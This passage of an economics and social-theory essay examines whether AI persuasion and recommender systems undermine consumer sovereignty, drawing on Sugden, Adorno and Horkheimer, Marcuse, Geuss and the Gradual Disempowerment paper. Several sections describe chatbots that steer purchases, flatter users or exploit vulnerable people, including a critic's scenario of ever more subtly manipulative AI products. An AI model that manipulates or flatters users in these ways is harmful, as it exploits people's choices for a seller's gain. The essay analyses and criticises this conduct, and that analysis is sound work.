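Now suppose a rule stops anyone from trading more than two bags, and Ben buys two. Exchanging three bags for $12 is feasible, but the rule forbids it and neither trader has an available trade that beats it, so the criterion is not met. If Ben never wants more than two bags, the rule harms no one by their own preferences, and the outcome may be Pareto efficient. The criterion is still not met, because Ben might have wanted a third bag.

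### Why competitive markets meet it

Sugden proves that a competitive equilibrium always meets the criterion. His proof takes any feasible combination of trades and values each person's trade at market prices, counting what she gains as positive and what she gives up as negative. Whatever one person gains, another gives up, so the values add up to zero. If every trade is worth zero, each person can either make hers at market prices or make a better one. Otherwise, someone's trade is worth less than zero. She could make the same changes to her other goods at market prices and keep more money, so she has a better trade available.

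This proof does not depend on what anyone wants, whereas the proof of the first welfare theorem assumes that people buy the bundle they rank highest.

The Strong Opportunity Criterion applies the same test to every group of people, using only what the group's members own. A group can have just one member, so everyone must be free to keep what they started with. Competitive equilibrium meets this criterion too. In a very large economy, almost nothing else does, because people who face different prices could do better by trading with one another. Neither criterion concerns how wealth is distributed, so an economy can meet both while some people can afford almost nothing.

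Bernheim pointed out that an economy either meets the criterion or doesn't, so it can't be used to rank imperfect economies. In reply, Sugden sketched a way to compare them, in which opportunity grows if more feasible combinations of trades are either on offer or beaten by something on offer. Removing a barrier between two competitive economies increases opportunity in this sense, even though some people will face worse prices.

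### Persuasion, hidden offers and personal prices

In Sugden's model, a fixed rule determines what each person will choose from any opportunity set. The rule can reflect moods and the layout of a shop, as long as these influences don't depend on other people's opportunities or decisions. A chatbot that rewrites its sales pitch for each customer breaks this condition, because its owner's decisions help determine what the customer chooses.

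The theorem holds as long as markets still clear, because the second part of the criterion doesn't mention choices. But this also means that it ignores persuasion. By Sugden's measure, people in the bookshop experiments had the same opportunities whether they used the search page or the persuasive chatbot, although the chatbot changed many of their choices. The opportunity argument therefore still defends the authority claim, since nobody stopped these people from choosing another book. That defence is valuable, but it gives us no reason to think that their choices directed production or did them any good.

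Hidden offers raise a different problem. Suppose a man's assistant shows him a pack of batteries for $12 and leaves out a shop that sells the same pack for $9. If the cheaper offer counts in his opportunity set, the market may meet the criterion, though he had no practical way to accept an offer he didn't know about. If it doesn't count, the market fails the criterion, since he and the shop could make the $9 trade and neither has a better option. Sugden acknowledges that whether people can take up the other options in their budgets depends on features of markets outside the model, such as firms holding stock.

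The 2004 model depends on the related assumption that consumers, who may be irrational in many ways, always buy at the lowest price on offer. Competition among profit-seeking traders then protects them, because any trader who overcharges them loses their business to a cheaper one. An assistant that controls which prices a shopper sees can remove that protection without making her any less rational.

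Personal prices can fail the criterion. Suppose a platform lets Ben buy or sell coffee at $4 a bag and lets his neighbour Dan do so at $6. Ben could sell Dan a bag for $5, which is more than the platform would pay Ben and less than it would charge Dan. If the platform doesn't let them make this trade, they lack an opportunity that both might want. In the model, people can pass on anything they own, so the model doesn't cover products such as a subscription tied to one person's account.

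### What Sugden asks of sellers

Sugden thinks there are limits to what sellers may do. *Spurious Complexity and Common Standards in Markets for Consumer Goods* (Gaudeul and Sugden, 2007) studies firms that make their prices needlessly complicated so that customers can't compare them. Competition can counter this if rivals adopt a common way of stating prices, because customers can then find the best offer more easily. Sugden also accepts some regulation of such complexity.

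Lyons and Sugden go further. They cite a survey in which only 9 per cent of British insurance customers thought it fair to charge a man £500 to renew cover that a new customer could get for £300. Economists who judge markets by welfare may find little to object to, since the practice can simply move money from inattentive customers to attentive ones. Lyons and Sugden say that it can still be unfair, and set three conditions for a firm's dealings with each customer:

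- No deception: people with normal expectations about the market can understand what they are agreeing to.
- No hindrance: the firm doesn't obstruct customers who want to leave or deal with someone else.
- No exploitation of the observably vulnerable: the firm doesn't knowingly take advantage of someone whose ability to understand or compare offers is impaired.

A firm should also be willing to explain in public why it uses a practice. Under these rules, a platform deceives its customers if it promotes its own products without saying so, or secretly sets personal prices when people expect fixed ones. It may set personal prices openly, although Lyons and Sugden note that this can make shopping around harder. A seller need not mention its rivals' lower prices, but an assistant that claimed to search the whole market would presumably deceive people if it left out the $9 batteries.

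The rules allow a good deal of preference shaping. Lyons and Sugden think a firm may make an honest offer look as attractive as possible to maximise its profit, and they don't treat ordinary psychological biases as a form of vulnerability. The bookshop chatbot that came with a warning and labels might therefore be fair, though it still steered many of its users. The third condition could matter more as AI improves, because it covers vulnerability that a firm infers from data, and a chatbot might infer from conversation that a man has dementia or has just lost his wife. But a firm breaks this condition by giving such a person worse terms than other customers. A companion app that charged the widower its usual fee while he grew increasingly dependent on it could therefore meet all three conditions.

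### Learning, self-constraint and agency

Christian Schubert's *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) argues that Sugden's "responsible person", who identifies with whatever she will want later and never wishes to restrict her future options, lacks psychological substance. Real people sometimes limit their own choices to become who they want to be. Schubert would ask whether institutions let people try out and learn new preferences.

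Sugden replies that most people would rather go to a well-stocked supermarket than to a small shop selling only exotic products they have never tried, which suggests that they care more about getting what they already want than about learning new wants. He admits that markets are bad at helping people constrain themselves. For example, a woman who buys an app that locks her phone at eleven can buy a way to unlock it at midnight from another company. He accepts that his criterion may need amending for such cases, but he considers them exceptional.

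In *Normative Economics Without the Concept of Preference*, Mitrouchev illustrates the problem with an example from Sugden's book. Jane wants to choose between fruit and cake today but wants only fruit to be available tomorrow. By Sugden's criterion, it is better for her to have both options on both days, but a liberal who respects her choices should also respect her choice to limit tomorrow's options.

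The evidence on phones suggests such cases are more common than Sugden believes. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most people who could set time limits on their apps did so. Phone apps are only one kind of product, but AI companions are more like them than like groceries.

Dold and Rizzo argue that someone who cares about her sense of agency, the feeling that she controls her choices, may prefer fewer options. Their example is a hypermarket opening in a small German town. Sugden answers that a sense of agency is like health, one of the many things people can pursue with the opportunities they have. But he concedes that a resident might want to avoid the hypermarket because she fears its effect on her preferences, and yet be unable to resist its low prices. He also concedes that the hypermarket might shape its customers' preferences, which then spread to other residents without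 their having chosen anything. Sugden says that he says little about the first possibility in his book and doesn't consider the second.

The second concession matters most here, because a recommender system that gives a million people a taste for something can also affect what their friends want, and an argument based on each person's opportunities doesn't address this. *Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction but adds that people also need certain capabilities to feel in control. The woman who never thinks of cancelling her AI companion has the opportunity to cancel, but may have lost the habit of asking herself whether she wants to.

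### Sunstein on welfare

In *Voluntary agreements*, Sunstein (2021) thinks voluntary exchange generally deserves protection. But when people lack information or have biases, including adaptive preferences, he sees reason to help them, if necessary with mandates and bans. For instance, he supports fuel economy rules for cars because he believes buyers give too little attention to running costs, even when these are on the label. He thinks the kind of life people are able to have matters most, and that a market isn't justified merely because it is voluntary.

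Sugden answers that a policy to correct people's errors must begin by convincing them that they make those errors. Most people will admit that they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they have reason to want a regulator to check it. Car buyers may not agree that they neglect fuel costs, and if they don't, he thinks the argument for correcting them can't begin.

Researchers could apply this test to AI persuasion by telling people how a system influenced them and asking whether they would choose differently. When the bookshop researchers did something similar, most people who had kept a book from a persuasive chatbot still kept it, so by Sugden's test they had no acknowledged error to correct. Sunstein could reply that heavy gamblers may also deny having a problem, and that denying it doesn't reduce their losses.

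Brennan and Kliemt (2021), in *Sugden's community of advantage*, doubt that Sugden can avoid making moral assumptions. They argue that he must either judge society from an impartial standpoint, which he rejects, or rely on norms of mutual respect that are not open to negotiation. Sugden replies that he is advising citizens in their role as buyers and sellers. He agrees that they may want something different as voters, and he doesn't claim that their wants as shoppers have more authority. The people of the German town could therefore shop at the hypermarket every week and still vote to keep it out.

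### Agreeing on the rules

Viktor Vanberg, an economist who builds on the work of James Buchanan, starts from citizens' choice of rules. He argues that markets and political institutions both get their legitimacy from voluntary agreement. People can choose only on the basis of the preferences they have now, and he thinks economists may inform those choices but have no authority to override them. Changing preferences are less of a problem on this view, because nobody has to calculate a person's welfare from them.

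This approach works better than Sugden's for people who want to limit their own later choices. Voters could agree in advance that a shopping assistant must reveal who pays it, or that a companion app must let users block themselves for a month with no way to undo it, without agreeing on which of a person's tastes are the true ones. People who expect an assistant to change what they want have a reason to settle such rules beforehand.

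Vanberg requires these choices to be voluntary and informed, but information may not be enough. Scott Halpern and colleagues (2013) asked terminally ill patients to choose between care aimed at comfort and care aimed at prolonging life. When the form had comfort already ticked, 77 per cent chose comfort, compared with 43 per cent when it had life extension ticked. After the researchers explained what they had done and let everyone choose again, only two of 132 patients changed their minds. Some may have been content with either kind of care, but telling people about an influence doesn't always undo it.

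Companies that shape people's tastes as shoppers could also influence their opinions as voters, including on rules for AI. Von Weizsäcker accepts socially formed preferences as a guide for policy only if rival influences compete to form them. A country where most people relied on one assistant for both shopping and news would not meet that condition.

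## False needs and the culture industry

In the 1940s, the German social theorists Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno argued that a handful of companies already had this kind of hold over people's tastes. Both belonged to the Frankfurt School, which combined the ideas of Karl Marx and Sigmund Freud. After the Nazis closed their institute, they went into exile in the United States, and by 1941 both were in Los Angeles, close to the Hollywood studios. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023), members of the group wanted to understand why workers, whom Marx had expected to rebel, so often submitted to authoritarian leaders. They thought mass culture was making people less able to imagine a world different from their own.

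The Frankfurt School asked whether people's wants keep them obedient, while the economists Dixit and Norman asked whether advertising leaves people worse off by their old tastes or their new ones. A satisfied consumer is not a counterexample to the Frankfurt School's complaint, because her satisfaction may be what keeps her from objecting. But this also makes it hard to know what would count as one.

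### The culture industry

Adorno and Horkheimer (1944), in *The Culture Industry*, described film, radio and magazines as a single system that produces culture to a formula. Viewers can tell from the start of a film how it will end, and a trained listener can guess the rest of a hit song from its first notes. In *Culture industry reconsidered*, an essay from 1963, Adorno (1991) explained that he and Horkheimer had dropped the phrase "mass culture" because it suggested that this culture came from the masses themselves.

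Studios replied that they only made what the public wanted. Adorno and Horkheimer saw a "circle of manipulation and retroactive need". Suppose a studio has a hit with a Western and makes five more, because producers distrust any script that doesn't resemble a past success. People who grow up on Westerns learn to enjoy them and find other films slow. They buy tickets for the next one, and the studio takes the sales as evidence that the public wants Westerns. A recommender that trains on the clicks of people it has already influenced repeats this circle in days instead of years.

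Adorno and Horkheimer thought the variety of products on offer was mostly an illusion. They claimed that any child interested in cars could see that Chryslers and General Motors cars were basically the same. In their view, expensive and cheap films differed mainly in their stars and budgets, and these grades of film served to sort the audience: "Something is provided for all so that none may escape." They used the term "pseudo individuality" for small differences that pass for character, such as a film star's curl of hair over one eye.

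*Theodor Adorno on the culture industry's mimetic regression* contains a passage from *Minima Moralia* in which Adorno argues that the industry counterfeits its customers' reactions by behaving like a customer itself. He compares films to a witch who hands a child some soup while mumbling about how lovely it is. A chatbot that calls a pair of shoes a wonderful choice similarly supplies a reaction before the buyer has had one.

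These critics end their chapter with consumers who feel compelled to buy products "even though they see through them", so they did not think audiences were simply fooled. If they are right, labels and warnings will have little effect, as was the case in the bookshop experiments.

The chapter offers observations but very little evidence. Adorno later admitted that researchers had not produced an airtight case that particular products did harm, but he thought it safe to assume that repeated exposure did harm over time. One of the chapter's guesses can be tested. Adorno and Horkheimer suspected that consumers would lose little if most cinemas and radio stations closed, because people felt obliged to use them only while they existed. The students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok were in a similar position, though that study did not cover films or songs.

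### Marcuse's true and false needs

Herbert Marcuse, another member of the group, supplied the standard that Rothbard had said Galbraith lacked. In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) called needs false if particular social interests impose them on a person to repress him and they perpetuate "toil, aggressiveness, misery, and injustice". He counted most wishes to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest as false needs. He held that only vital needs, such as food, clothing and housing, have an unqualified claim to satisfaction.

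Suppose a man works every Saturday to pay for a large car. He loves the car, but the payments keep him in a job he hates and make him afraid to join a strike. Marcuse would accept that the man's pleasure is real, but he called this condition "euphoria in unhappiness" and thought it harmful because it stops people from noticing what is wrong with their society and how they might change it.

Marcuse's definition of a false need covers both where the need comes from and what it does, and a need can meet one part without the other. A safety campaign may impose a wish for smoke alarms on parents without keeping anyone in toil. A mother may work nights to pay for her son's violin lessons because she loves music, though no company gave her the idea. The label fits best when somebody with power over people gains from a want that keeps them subordinate.

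The second part makes the theory partly testable. Marcuse's standard was the best development of every individual that existing resources allow, including a steady reduction in toil and poverty. If false needs kept people working, working hours should have stayed long as countries grew richer. In Germany, annual hours per worker fell from roughly 2,400 in 1950 to below 1,400, partly because more people now work part-time. In the United States they fell much less, from about 2,000 to 1,750. Both countries have plenty of cars and advertising, so consumer wants alone can't explain the difference. Unions, taxes and labour law probably matter at least as much.

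Marcuse thought that people must judge their own needs, but only "in the last analysis", once they are free to do so. Until then, he thought, we can't take their answers as their own. He also denied that any tribunal could rightly decide for them. This leaves nobody able to judge at present, and Marcuse admitted that he did not know how people under such effective domination could free themselves.

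The French sociologist Jean Baudrillard rejected the idea of true needs altogether. In *The Consumer Society* (1970), he argued that the economy produces needs as a system, rather than a particular want for each product. A washing machine cleans clothes, but it also signals comfort and standing, which other objects could signal instead. On this view, Galbraith was wrong to look for natural wants underneath the artificial ones. *Consumption Economics* discusses the two men together and extends Baudrillard's criticism to the idea of free consumer choice.

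Baudrillard's argument explains why a family might replace a washing machine that works, but it is much less plausible for needs such as water or pain relief. If every need is a product of the system, a want instilled by a chatbot is no more artificial than any other, so critics cannot object to it for being artificial. They could still object to who controls the system, but they would need another standard to explain what is wrong with that control.

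### Elitism, regress and audiences who answer back

Critics have often accused Adorno of snobbery, and his contempt for jazz gives them good reason. He replied that it is the industry that despises its audience. American producers said that their films had to suit eleven-year-olds, and Adorno thought they would have liked to turn adults into eleven-year-olds. He and Horkheimer also defended the circus and wrote that light entertainment is not a decadent form of art. *Adorno on film and mass culture* (Andrae, 1979) mentions earlier critics, such as F. R. Leavis and José Ortega y Gasset, who worried about the dangers of making culture democratic, whereas Adorno worried that it was not democratic at all.

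That answers the charge about his motives, but his judgement is still open to doubt. Jazz musicians were transforming their music while he was describing it as a formula. If such a careful listener could mistake an unfamiliar style for a standardised one, other critics may make the same mistake with video games or short videos.

A second objection is that the critic grew up in the same society as everyone else. If society's influence is total, his own views are suspect, and if he has escaped it, others can too. Rothbard jokingly made much the same objection to Galbraith. The best reply is that the influence is strong but incomplete. Adorno thought people keep a deep mistrust of what the culture industry gives them, and a critic can appeal to that mistrust without claiming to be wiser than they are.

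From the 1970s, researchers in cultural studies studied audiences directly. Stuart Hall had argued that viewers may accept a programme's intended meaning, adapt it or reject it. Tamar Liebes and Elihu Katz (1990) showed the American soap opera *Dallas* to groups from several cultures and found that viewers did not simply absorb what they saw. Russian emigrants to Israel looked for the message the producers wanted to plant, while Arab viewers often took the story as a lesson about the immorality of the rich.

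For *Reading the Romance* (1984), Janice Radway interviewed women in an American town who read romance novels, often several a week. They were choosy, and many used reading to claim an hour in which nobody could ask them for anything. Radway saw this as a small protest against their role at home, but she also suspected that it helped preserve the role by making it easier to bear. The protest counts against Adorno and Horkheimer, but Radway's suspicion is close to what they meant when they called amusement "the prolongation of work", a rest that prepares people for more work.

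Marcuse answered critics who thought he overrated the media by saying that people were already conditioned long before they turned on a television. This protects his theory from experiments that remove an app for six weeks. But if the conditioning starts so early, an AI companion is only a late addition to it, and banning the companion would change little.

### Geuss's test by reflection

The philosopher Raymond Geuss tried to work out what these critics could reasonably claim. In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), quoted in *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013), he says a critical theory aims at "making agents aware of hidden coercion" so that they can determine where their true interests lie. Geuss also insisted that evidence must be able to confirm or refute such a theory.

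Quentin Skinner, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books in 1982, explains the test that Geuss drew from Jürgen Habermas, a later member of the school. The test applies to beliefs that persuade people to accept institutions that restrict them. Such a belief is "reflectively unacceptable" if people hold it only because they wrongly think they came to it freely, and would give it up if they learned they had not.

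Habermas applied this to beliefs, but wants can be tested in a similar way, by asking whether a person would keep a want if she knew how she came by it. Suppose the woman with the espresso machine learns that her assistant showed her 140 coffee videos because it predicted that she would spend more. She might laugh and make another cup, and her want would then pass the test. It would fail if the machine lost its charm because she had thought the hobby was her own idea.

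This test avoids much of the trouble with Marcuse's. A person can begin with what she already cares about, so nobody has to draw up a list of true needs or wait for a free society. Skinner also defends the test against the charge of paternalism. A man who wants to spend every waking hour drinking gin may have good reasons to stop, and a friend who points them out doesn't wrong him.

The test has weaknesses too. A want can have a bad origin and still be worth keeping. If a boy took up chess because his father bribed him, the bribe gives him no reason to give it up at forty. Geuss held that a suspicious origin is at best a sign that a belief may be false. A reviewer in the London Review of Books (*ideal speech*) admired the book but called the appeal to origins opaque.

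People also reflect using tastes that the influence helped form. Most of the bookshop's customers and nearly all of Scott Halpern's terminally ill patients kept to their choices after learning what had influenced them. A critic might answer that this shows how deep the influence goes, but then both passing and failing the test would count as proof of manipulation, and the test could not show whether anyone had been manipulated.

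Companies that keep records of what they showed each user could run a better version. They could give a random half of their coffee enthusiasts a true history of how the app had promoted coffee to them, and the other half an equally long history that left the promotion out. If many more people in the first group lost interest in coffee and had still not regained it months later, their desire for it would have depended on not knowing where that desire came from.

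Even then, knowledge might not free anyone. Skinner points out that an institution can survive long after people stop believing in it. A student who knows exactly why she is on TikTok still has to use it because her friends do.

### Tailored culture and generative AI

Several scholars have recently applied these ideas to platforms. In *Capitalismo de plataformas y cultura administrada*, Carrasco-Campos (2025) argues that personalised recommendations are a refined form of pseudo-individuality. Following the media theorist Christian Fuchs, he writes that platforms personalise users for the market more than they personalise content for users. He thinks even rebellious-looking styles, such as deliberately ugly or absurd videos, soon become recognisable formats for holding attention.

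Mao (2026), in *論演算法時代的文化工業*, argues that Adorno and Horkheimer's main point was that industry was taking over people's ability to make sense of their own experience, not that high culture differs from low. Mao thinks platforms go further by profiling people and continually adjusting their attention and desires. *The Man, The Artist, The Machine* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, also examines AI's critics, and treats the habit of seeing AI as either saviour or destroyer as a symptom of older contradictions in how people relate to technology. Both works are theoretical, but other researchers have measured whether culture is becoming more uniform.

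Whether recommenders reduce variety depends on whether we measure it for each person or across people. In the Spotify experiment, personalised recommendations narrowed each listener's range of podcasts but raised variety across all listeners by about 6 per cent, so their listening became less alike. This is nearly the opposite of Adorno and Horkheimer's complaint in the 1940s that radio gave everyone the same programmes.

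Generative AI seems to make creative work less varied. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with plot ideas from a language model. Readers rated stories about 8 per cent more novel when the writers could use up to five AI ideas than when they had no help, and the least creative writers gained most. Each writer therefore had a reason to use the model, but the AI-assisted stories were more like one another.

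The uniformity can also favour one culture over another. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had 118 Indians and Americans write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions made the two groups' writing more alike, mainly because the Indians wrote more like the Americans. When people began to name a favourite food or holiday, the system tended to suggest pizza and Christmas.

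Switching to another company's model may not help much. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. This is better evidence of illusory choice than Adorno and Horkheimer had for their claim that Chrysler and General Motors cars were basically the same, though it only covers what models write when they have little information about the reader.

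Tailoring can reduce this sameness. Yun Wan and Yoram Kalman (2025) repeated the story experiment with plot ideas from ten AI "personas", which differed in cultural background, style of thinking and favourite genre. The stories were as varied as the ones people wrote without AI. So the sameness comes partly from how people set up the models, and a company could remove much of it.

Adorno and Horkheimer would probably have compared the ten personas to different grades of film, which offer something for everyone while hiding how uniform the culture is. They would have a point if all the stories served the same purpose, such as keeping readers on an app. But their charge of uniformity can't be refuted if both uniform and varied culture count as evidence for it. These experiments also didn't measure what readers came to want, and people can enjoy similar stories without being any less free.

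A better test of a personalised feed is whether it serves wants that earn the company nothing. A man might like videos about football, cooking and repairing his old phone. The feed might show him a wide variety of football and cooking videos but few about repairs, because those make him less likely to buy a new phone. Researchers could ask people what they want to see more of, compare the answers with what the feed shows them, and check whether unprofitable wants go unmet more often than profitable ones.

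## Whether markets can still tie production to human interests

If a man wants to repair his old phone and his video app never shows him how, a rival app can win him over by showing him. This is how markets are supposed to correct a company that ignores what people want. But if the first app can cheaply make him lose interest in repairs, the rival's repair videos won't attract him. If sellers could change people's preferences this way for many products, competition would no longer keep production close to people's interests.

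### The argument and an example

In full, the argument has five steps:

1. Markets serve people because a company can sell only by satisfying wants that it doesn't control.
2. AI makes it cheaper to change what people want.
3. Companies choose the cheaper way to raise revenue, so they will put more effort into changing wants and less into satisfying them.
4. What people spend will then carry less information about their interests.
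5. Production follows spending, so it will serve those interests less well.

Suppose a company sells a blender for $85. It could fit a better motor for $10 and charge $100, which would add $5 in profit per blender. Or it could leave the blender alone and spend $12 per customer persuading people that it is worth $100, which would add only $3. So it fits the better motor. If AI then cuts the cost of persuasion to $6, persuasion adds $9, and the company chooses it over the better motor.

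A buyer who values the better motor at $20 gains $5 by paying $15 more for the improved blender. If the company instead persuades her to pay $15 more for the old one, she is $15 worse off by her earlier valuation. Switching from improvement to persuasion earns the company an extra $4 and costs her $20, yet the sales records show a $100 blender either way. Rothbard's argument that serving an existing want is cheaper than inventing one holds when persuasion costs $12 but not when it costs $6.

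The example assumes that the company gains no more from doing both than from doing one. If the motor and the persuasion each added $15 separately, the company would have done both from the start, and cheaper persuasion would not deprive customers of a better motor. The two can even reinforce each other, because a customer who tries a blender because of an advertisement will recommend it only if it works well. Companies will therefore neglect quality only where persuasion can replace it.

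Consumer spending can become a less reliable sign of quality even if no company neglects quality. Suppose sales of 100 products rise in a year, 80 because the products improved and 20 because of persuasion. If persuasion then becomes cheaper and lifts the sales of another 80 products, only 80 of the 180 products with rising sales will have improved. An investor who treats rising sales as a sign of a better product would have been right 80% of the time before the change, but only 44% of the time after it.

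AI also makes many products cheaper to improve. If the better motor cost only $4, it would add $11 in profit and the company would fit it again. The outcome depends on whether the cost of improving the product or the cost of persuading customers falls further. For a software company, both may fall together, but a nursing home can automate its sales calls much more easily than it can make attentive staff cheaper.

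The evidence is weakest for the claim that AI makes wants cheaper to change. Persuasive messages have become cheap, and the bookshop experiments show that chatbots can steer choices between similar products. But hardly anyone has measured what it costs to create a lasting want. Steering can distort sales figures while it continues, but its effects may disappear once the seller stops or the buyer gets better advice.

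### Three ways for purchases to lose their influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because people guide them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output and payments for labour about 60 per cent. If AI replaces people in most of their roles, both kinds of influence weaken.

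People can lose influence without any AI system seizing power. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to those that don't, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less need of its citizens. Problems in one system can then spread to others, as when companies use their wealth to influence politics. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. In the absolute case, AI systems might outbid people for land and energy.

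Purchases could stop guiding production towards human interests for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Consumers could lose their income. A man without wages still wants coffee, but nobody will grow it for him if he can't pay. Giving him money would solve that problem. AI agents could also make purchases on consumers' behalf. The man would still have his money and his wants, but errors shared by many agents would move prices, so he would need better agents.

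In the third case, consumers keep their money and make their own decisions, but sellers have formed their wants. Neither of the other remedies would help. Like the pensioner whom a chatbot drew into online bingo, these consumers would spend any extra money on what sellers had taught them to want, and a perfectly obedient agent would order it for them.

Kulveit and colleagues devote their chapter on the economy mainly to lost income and delegated decisions. They discuss how wants are shaped in their chapter on culture, where they expect AI to find and exploit psychological weaknesses faster than societies can learn to resist. They accept that culture has always formed people's preferences, but think we can still ask whether a cultural pattern is good for the people who adopt it. The blender example connects the two chapters, because a change in what people value changes what factories make.

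### What the critics say

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical post, accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that humanity as a whole would lose its economic power. Some people will still own capital, which AI can invest for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than half and give the money to people. The critic therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few humans. He or she guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, is about ten times more likely than everyone being disempowered by AI that does what its makers intend.

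This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose, but people who own no capital could still lose. The rich have always had more votes in Fetter's democracy of pennies, and an economy that served only a few thousand owners would still tie production to human interests, though not to most people's.

The critic is also less worried about culture, arguing that people with money will dominate the demand for it, that those whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy the people who flourish. The point about copying has some force, but the point about demand assumes that sellers don't shape people's demand, which is the question in dispute.

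The critic also sketches a scenario in which the worry comes true. Hundreds of companies compete to sell AI products that flatter and manipulate their users a little more subtly each year. Truthful systems remain on sale, but most people come to prefer the manipulative ones and dismiss the evidence against them. The critic found this scenario more convincing than expected. Its most plausible feature is that nobody has to take truthful systems off the market, because people stop wanting them.

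In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, and that they leave out conflict and organised resistance. People may react to a threat before it arrives, and their reaction can change what happens. The long campaign against smoking supports this view, though campaigners had a more obvious target than opponents of AI may have. Jedlička also notes that people can become attached to AI, so public reaction may not always slow its spread.

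### What limits persuasion

A rival manufacturer could tell shoppers that the $100 blender still has its old motor, and would gain if they then bought its blender instead. But exposing a trick isn't always profitable. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson (2006) explained why with the example of a hotel. Suppose each room costs $100 to provide, but the hotel charges $80 because guests will unwittingly overspend by $20 on extras such as the minibar. If an honest rival charges $100 and warns people about the minibar, they learn to book the $80 room and bring their own drinks. The rival gains nothing from the warning, so no hotel gives it.

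The same could happen with a free chatbot funded by a few users who overspend when they follow its recommendations. A rival that charges a fee could explain the problem to everyone, but the people who understood would have the least reason to pay the fee, because they could keep using the free chatbot and ignore its recommendations while other users' spending funded it.

Disappointed customers are a stronger check. In the blender example, persuasion earns the company $4 more per customer than fitting the better motor. The company will go back to the better motor if disappointing customers costs it more than $4 each in later profit. Suppose a satisfied customer is worth $10 in future profit, and everyone who finds out about the old motor leaves. If half of them find out, the company loses an average of $5 per customer, so the better motor is more profitable. If only a fifth find out, it loses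 $2, and persuasion is more profitable.

*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, 2023) studies the effect of how quickly users discover a product's quality. In the model, a platform repeatedly chooses which product to offer a user, who slowly learns how good each one is. Some products have "glossiness", features that make them seem better than they are and delay the user's discovery of their faults. The user can't tell which products are glossy, but AI lets the platform predict it.

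If a bad product's surface appeal wears off quickly, AI makes the user better off, because she will soon reject the product and the platform gains more by finding her a good one. If the appeal lasts, the platform can profit from offering attractive products of low quality, and AI makes her worse off. A larger selection can add to the harm, because it gives the platform more of these products to choose from.

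The model covers mistaken beliefs about quality, not changes in what people want. A lasting change in taste may be harder for the market to correct than such mistakes, because using the product reveals no fault.

The Nobel-winning economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that competition can itself produce manipulation. They define "phishing" as getting people to do things that benefit the phisher but not themselves. Supermarket queues tend to be about equally long because shoppers keep looking for a shorter one. Businesses look for unused opportunities in the same way, so sooner or later one will exploit any human weakness it can profit from. One of their examples is Cinnabon, a chain that sells very sweet cinnamon rolls where tired travellers will smell them.

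On this account, one owner's honesty makes little difference. A blender company that kept the better motor out of principle would earn $5 a customer while its rivals earned $9, and the rivals could use the extra $4 to undercut it. Competition would then lower the price, which helps buyers, but it wouldn't bring back the better motor. The book relies heavily on examples, so it doesn't show how much of the economy works this way. Akerlof and Shiller also praise people who resist manipulation, such as product testers, honest traders and regulators, whose successes show that it isn't inevitable.

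Word of mouth spreads disappointment to people who haven't bought yet. It works best for faults that anyone can describe, such as a blender that can't crush ice, and less well when a chatbot tells each customer something different, because customers can't easily compare what they heard. The critic's argument that people will copy those who flourish has a similar limit. Neighbours may notice that a man has lost his savings but not that he has slowly stopped seeing his friends. It may also take years to see whose life has gone well.

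Some needs are hard to shape. No campaign will stop people from needing food, sleep and relief from pain, and the critic points out that humans have strong instincts not to die. So farms will keep producing food as long as people can pay for it. But a need rarely determines which product will satisfy it. A hungry person can eat lentils or crisps, and a lonely person can join a choir or talk to an AI companion. A seller can leave the need alone and try to make its product the usual way of meeting it. The seller may earn more if its product relieves loneliness for only an hour, because the user then comes back.

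An agent loyal to the buyer could ignore the sales talk and check the motor. Agents could also protect people who don't use them. Suppose three in ten customers have agents that won't pay more than $85 for the old blender, and the company has to spend $6 per customer trying to persuade all ten. It gains $15 from only seven of them, so after that spending its average gain is $4.50 per customer, less than the $5 it would gain from the better motor. The company therefore fits the better motor, which benefits all ten customers.

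This protection disappears if the company can tell the two groups apart. It can then persuade the seven at a profit of $9 each and sell the better motor to the other three. Personalised selling therefore stops careful shoppers from keeping quality up for everyone else, a harm that studies of individual customers would miss.

Competition is most likely to correct manipulation when people buy a product often, can soon judge it for themselves and see the same offer as their neighbours, as is mostly the case with groceries. It is more likely to reward manipulation when people buy something once, when the harm comes late, or when the product changes the tastes they judge it by. Investment advice and AI companions are more worrying for these reasons.

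### Disclosure and the EU's ban on manipulative AI

Laws can make persuasion less profitable. In the blender example, a law would have to add an expected cost of more than $4 a customer before the company went back to the motor. Disclosure rules usually add much less. Since November 2025, for instance, New York has required sellers to say when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. These notices help journalists and regulators, but the bookshop experiments with labels suggest that buyers may not use them well.

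Disclosure can even backfire. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough, so they ended up worse off than without disclosure.

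The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulation outright since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if the technique leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

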